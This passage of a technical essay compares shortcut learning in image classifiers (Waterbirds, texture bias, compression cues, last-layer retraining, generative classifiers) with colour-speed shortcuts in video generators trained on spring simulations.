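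Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a test called Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, averaged 97.3% accuracy on new pictures with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set, but only 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background. A classifier that used only the background would average 95% and score 0% on the worst combination.

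The network classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, each of which it had seen about 300 times. It had apparently memorised many of these exceptions without learning to ignore the background. This strengthens the earlier concern that a video generator might merely memorise a few fast red masses added to its training clips.

Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to minimise the loss on whichever group was doing worst. This raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%, or to 86.0% when they stopped training after one pass through the data, before the network could fit every picture.

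The third test involves no planted correlation. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, using a program that repaints one picture in the texture of another. People and networks then chose among 16 categories. When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time for people and 22.1% of the time for a ResNet-50.

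Texture was evidently a good guide to the category of the original photographs. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the right ImageNet category in its top five guesses 70.0% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues then gave every photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, which is roughly what random recolouring would do to the spring clips. The small-patch network's top-five accuracy on these pictures was only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape in 81% of the cases where shape and texture conflicted.

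### The dispute over texture

Unlike a video of a fast red mass, an image of a cat with elephant skin has no correct answer, and Geirhos and colleagues told their participants so. Their test measures a preference between shape and texture, and later researchers have disputed what it shows about how networks recognise ordinary pictures.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the method. The "texture" in the images also contained colours and bits of outline. It filled the background as well as the object, so it covered more area than the shape. People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

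Only the second objection applies to the spring test, and only loosely. The simulator changes colour without changing the motion, and a tracking program measures the result. But the two cues are not evenly matched, because colour is easier to detect than speed.

Burgert and colleagues prefer to remove one feature at a time and measure how much accuracy survives:

| Feature suppressed | Method | Humans | Ordinary ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, modern training |
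|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | smoothing that keeps edges | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Overall shape | shuffling a 3 × 3 grid of patches | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape | shuffling a 6 × 6 grid of patches | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Colour | conversion to grey | 100% | 92% | 95% |

They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this reliance. But the treatments differ in strength. By their measures, the smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while a 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. They acknowledge that shuffling also creates false edges between patches. The gap between 80% and 28% therefore overstates how much more the network depends on local shape than on texture.

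The results of the two experiments can both be correct. A network may rely on texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still classify images fairly well when texture is reduced. Turning the failed spring inputs purple was a similar test, and it usually restored the observed speed. The model may therefore follow colour when colour and motion conflict without needing colour to get the speed right.

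### Shortcuts in current vision encoders

More recent work has found shortcuts that people can't see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features for other programs to use. Cameras and image compression leave faint traces in the pixels, and pictures of some subjects tend to have particular traces. For instance, photographers often use long lenses for football.

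To measure whether an encoder relies on these traces, they classify a picture by finding its nearest neighbours among labelled pictures. The labelled pictures with the same processing as the test picture are those of the correct category in one condition, which corresponds to an aligned input, and those of the wrong categories in the other, which corresponds to a conflict input. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions shows how much the processing interferes with classification.

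Stojnić and colleagues then created a correlation by assigning one of 22 JPEG compression settings to each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and varied the share of pictures that used the assigned setting. The interference grew as the share increased. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell noticeably when the correlation was strong.

A compression setting shared by about 45 categories cannot identify any one of them, so the network still needed information about the subject of the picture. It used the compression as well, just as the spring shortcut combines colour with information from the frames. In the sound simulations described earlier, the shortcut nearly disappeared when each appearance covered several events, but the compression result shows that this doesn't always happen.

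The correlations in real collections are weaker, but they seem to matter. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link between compression and category was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive, but the two collections also differ in other ways. A cleaner comparison used three sets of 6.4 million captioned web pictures, chosen so that the link between subject and camera settings was weak, typical or strong. Training on the strong set consistently produced the most interference.

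These results make it more plausible that a video generator could learn an imperfect cue from ordinary footage. They are far from showing that such a cue would override a clearly visible speed, because a cue can influence an encoder's prediction without determining it.

Correcting one cue may also weaken others that nobody has listed. When Stojnić and colleagues made encoders less sensitive to JPEG compression, the encoders also became less sensitive to other traces. But in the sound simulations with perfect cues, correcting two of three appearance features left the whole shortcut in place. Compression, resizing and camera traces all alter fine pixel detail, so one correction may affect several of them, whereas an object's colour and its background have less in common.

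### How close is the match?

Classifiers and video generators seem most alike in when they fail. Both can do well on data similar to their training data but badly when the cue is misleading. The spring row below uses the pretrained Wan model trained directly on the biased clips.

| Test | Cue alone is right in training | Correct feature alone is right in training | Score on data like the training data | Score when the cue misleads |
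|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 85% | 75% | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Waterbirds | 95% | close to 100% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Spring | 100% | close to 100% when enough motion is visible | 96.1% | 9.4% |

(In the Colored MNIST test set, the cue misleads on 90% of the pictures.)

In both classifier tests, one rule has a lower training loss than the other. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than the digit does, so a network that minimises its training error should use colour. This makes Colored MNIST more like the surgeons' ink marks than the spring. In Waterbirds, the bird predicts the label better than the background does, and a network that used only the background would get 5% of the training pictures wrong. The two rules are much closer to equal training loss in the spring clips with plenty of visible motion.

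The closest classifier experiment is in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained deep neural networks (DNNs) on data with several cues, all equally useful for the task. The networks still relied on some cues more than others, and colour was among the most used. Kang and colleagues' ranking for video generators put colour first.

Scimeca and colleagues explain why image classifiers tend to learn simple cues using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce something. They found that far more of a network's possible weight settings correspond to simple cues than to complex ones, so training is more likely to end at one of those settings.

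This explanation fits the spring results only in part. "Red means slow" is a short rule, but the model still has to get the details of the swing from the frames, so the shortcut only partly simplifies the task. If colour-based solutions were vastly more common, nearly every trained model should follow the colour consistently, but none of the three small spring models that Wang and colleagues examined most closely did so.

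More training helped both the Waterbirds network and the spring models. The ordinary Waterbirds network's accuracy on its worst group rose from 6.7% after one pass through the data to 60.0% at the end of training. The spring models' physics-follow rate also rose, though much less. The Waterbirds network could learn from exceptions in its data, but the spring clips contain none, so the two improvements may have different causes.

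### Reading a feature and writing one

Wang and colleagues claim that a model contains the right motion without using it. Burgert and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report a similar pattern in image classifiers, which can carry information about shape in their deeper layers without consistently using it to classify.

One way to test for such information is to retrain only the last layer. That layer typically computes a score

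w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from picture x, and w is a list of learned weights. Retraining keeps φ and fits new weights w′ on data in which the cue no longer predicts the label. If the new scores are right for waterbirds on land, φ(x) must have contained information about the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson developed this method in 2022, in a paper called *Last Layer Re-training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

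The data for the refit have to break the correlation. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tried a version for cases where nobody has labelled the backgrounds, which only balances the numbers of waterbirds and landbirds. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 31.6%, against 32.2% for ordinary training. Equal numbers of the two kinds of bird can still appear on their usual backgrounds 95% of the time, so this says little about the full method. (Both figures are well below Sagawa and colleagues' 60.0%, probably in part because these networks started without pretraining.)

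Last-layer retraining can also be fragile. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that the method's accuracy fell sharply on a version of Colored MNIST in which the images within a group changed between training and testing.

The edits in the spring experiments work differently. If d is a change to the features, an edited linear layer gives

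w · (φ(x) + d) = w · φ(x) + w · d.

The last term is the same for every picture, so a large enough d can make the answer "waterbird" whether or not φ(x) contains anything about the bird. The retrained score w′ · φ(x) has no such term, so it can be right across many pictures only if the features distinguish them.

Last-layer retraining is thus better evidence that the information is present, but weaker evidence about the original network, because it replaces the layer that makes the decision. A spring edit changes no weights, so if it succeeds, the model's own later blocks can turn the edited activations into the right motion. The formula is only a simplified case, because those blocks are not linear and the best edit depends on the phase of the swing. The video counterpart of last-layer retraining is the probe of unedited runs described earlier.

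Stojnić and colleagues' results show that how easily a feature can be read from a network is a poor measure of how much it affects the network's answers. In their experiments with web pictures, the interference rose with the strength of the correlation, but the accuracy of linear readouts of the camera settings showed a less conclusive pattern.

### One label or a whole video

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. It can spread its confidence over several of them, but it cannot answer with something halfway between a cat and an elephant. For one picture of a cat with elephant skin, the ResNet-50 assigned 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a lemur) and 9.6% to black swan, which left almost nothing for cats.

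A video generator can produce an intermediate speed, which affects how its scores should be compared with a classifier's. Geirhos and colleagues exclude answers that match neither cue, while the physics-follow rate counts intermediate speeds as failures. Under their scoring, the directly trained Wan would follow the observed motion on 12 of 87 inputs (14%) instead of 12 of 128 (9%).

A video generator outputs colour as well as taking it as input, so it can apply the learned association between colour and speed in reverse, changing a purple mass to the colour that goes with its speed. A bird classifier shown a waterbird on land cannot change the land into water, because it outputs only a label.

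An image classifier receives only one picture as evidence, whereas a video generator can receive more frames of the same motion. Wang and colleagues found that with 65 visible frames instead of eight, it took stronger conflicting colours to override the observed motion, for both fast and slow swings. The nearest equivalent for a bird classifier would be a larger or sharper picture of the bird.

The correct answer is also partly visible in the generator's input. A user could therefore in principle detect the spring error in a single video without knowing anything about the training data, whereas checking a bird classifier requires someone who knows the species.

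Action recognisers, which label what people are doing in a video, fall between image classifiers and video generators. They receive motion, as a generator does, but return a label. If most training clips of swimming show a pool, the model can use the pool as a shortcut, as classifiers use water in Waterbirds. A clip of someone making swimming movements in a gym would put the motion and the setting in conflict. More frames could help the model, as they help the spring models, but it could not produce a compromise or redraw the gym. *SemanticMoments* describes a reliance on appearance in video encoders that may be a related weakness.

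### Do generative models avoid shortcuts?

Li and colleagues found that a classifier built from a generative model is much less prone to shortcuts than an ordinary one, which seems to contradict the video experiments.

An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of a label y given a picture x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), a model of what pictures with each label look like, and picks the label that makes p(x | y) · p(y) largest. For pictures, Li and colleagues used diffusion models. They added noise to the picture, had the model remove it once given the label "waterbird" and once given the label "landbird", and chose the label with the smaller average error over several noise samples.

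They compared the two kinds of classifier on five datasets, training all of them from scratch:

| Dataset | Task | Ordinary classifier, hard cases | Generative classifier, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | kind of bird | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | tissue slides from a new hospital | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | satellite images from the worst region | 27.5% | 35.8% |
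| CivilComments | toxic comments | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The gain sometimes came with lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In the experiment on comments, which used a language model instead of a diffusion model, that accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

Li and colleagues argue that an ordinary classifier stops learning from a picture once the cue lets it predict the right label confidently. A model of the whole picture has more to learn, because it must account for the bird as well as the background. They checked this on the comments by tracking how strongly each example changed the network. The effect of typical examples soon vanished in the ordinary classifier but persisted in the generative one. Adding the task of generating the text without its label did not help, and left accuracy on hard cases at about 35%, compared with 61.4% for the generative classifier. The improvement therefore came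 from modelling the input given the label, not from learning to generate alone.

A spring generator instead learns p(future | observed frames). The colour is in those frames, so the model conditions on it just as an ordinary classifier conditions on its picture. For the same reason, Li and colleagues describe language models that answer a question from its context as discriminative, their term for the ordinary kind. By that standard, the spring generator is a discriminative model with unusually detailed output, and its failures do not contradict their result.

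The strength of the cue differs too. It fails in 5% of Waterbirds examples and in none of the spring clips. Li and colleagues show how much this could matter in a simple case where the label is +1 or −1. A core feature equals the label plus random noise with standard deviation 0.15, and a cue has the same sign as the label with probability 0.9. They also added about a thousand features of pure noise. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative method, put almost no weight on the cue after as few as 16 examples. Logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, relied on the cue until it had thousands of examples.

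With unlimited data, one can work out from their set-up what each feature contributes to the generative method's score:

core feature: 2 / σ²

cue: (2ρ − 1) / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

With their settings, the core feature contributes about 89 and the cue about 4.4, so the core feature far outweighs the cue when they conflict. If the cue is right 99% of the time, its contribution rises to about 49. Above roughly 99.4%, the cue outweighs the core feature, and its contribution grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The generative method relies most on whichever feature agrees with the label most consistently, which is the cue under perfect confounding.

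The generative method also loses its advantage when the core feature is unreliable. When Li and colleagues raised σ from 0.15 to 0.6, it did consistently worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and hard cases. Short spring clips would also be an unfavourable case, because their eight frames sometimes barely reveal the speed.

A generative classifier trained on the spring clips would have trouble with a fast red mass for another reason. It would have to compare how well the clip fits "fast" and "slow", but the clip has the wrong colour for "fast" and the wrong motion for "slow". The answer would depend on which mismatch added more to the model's error.
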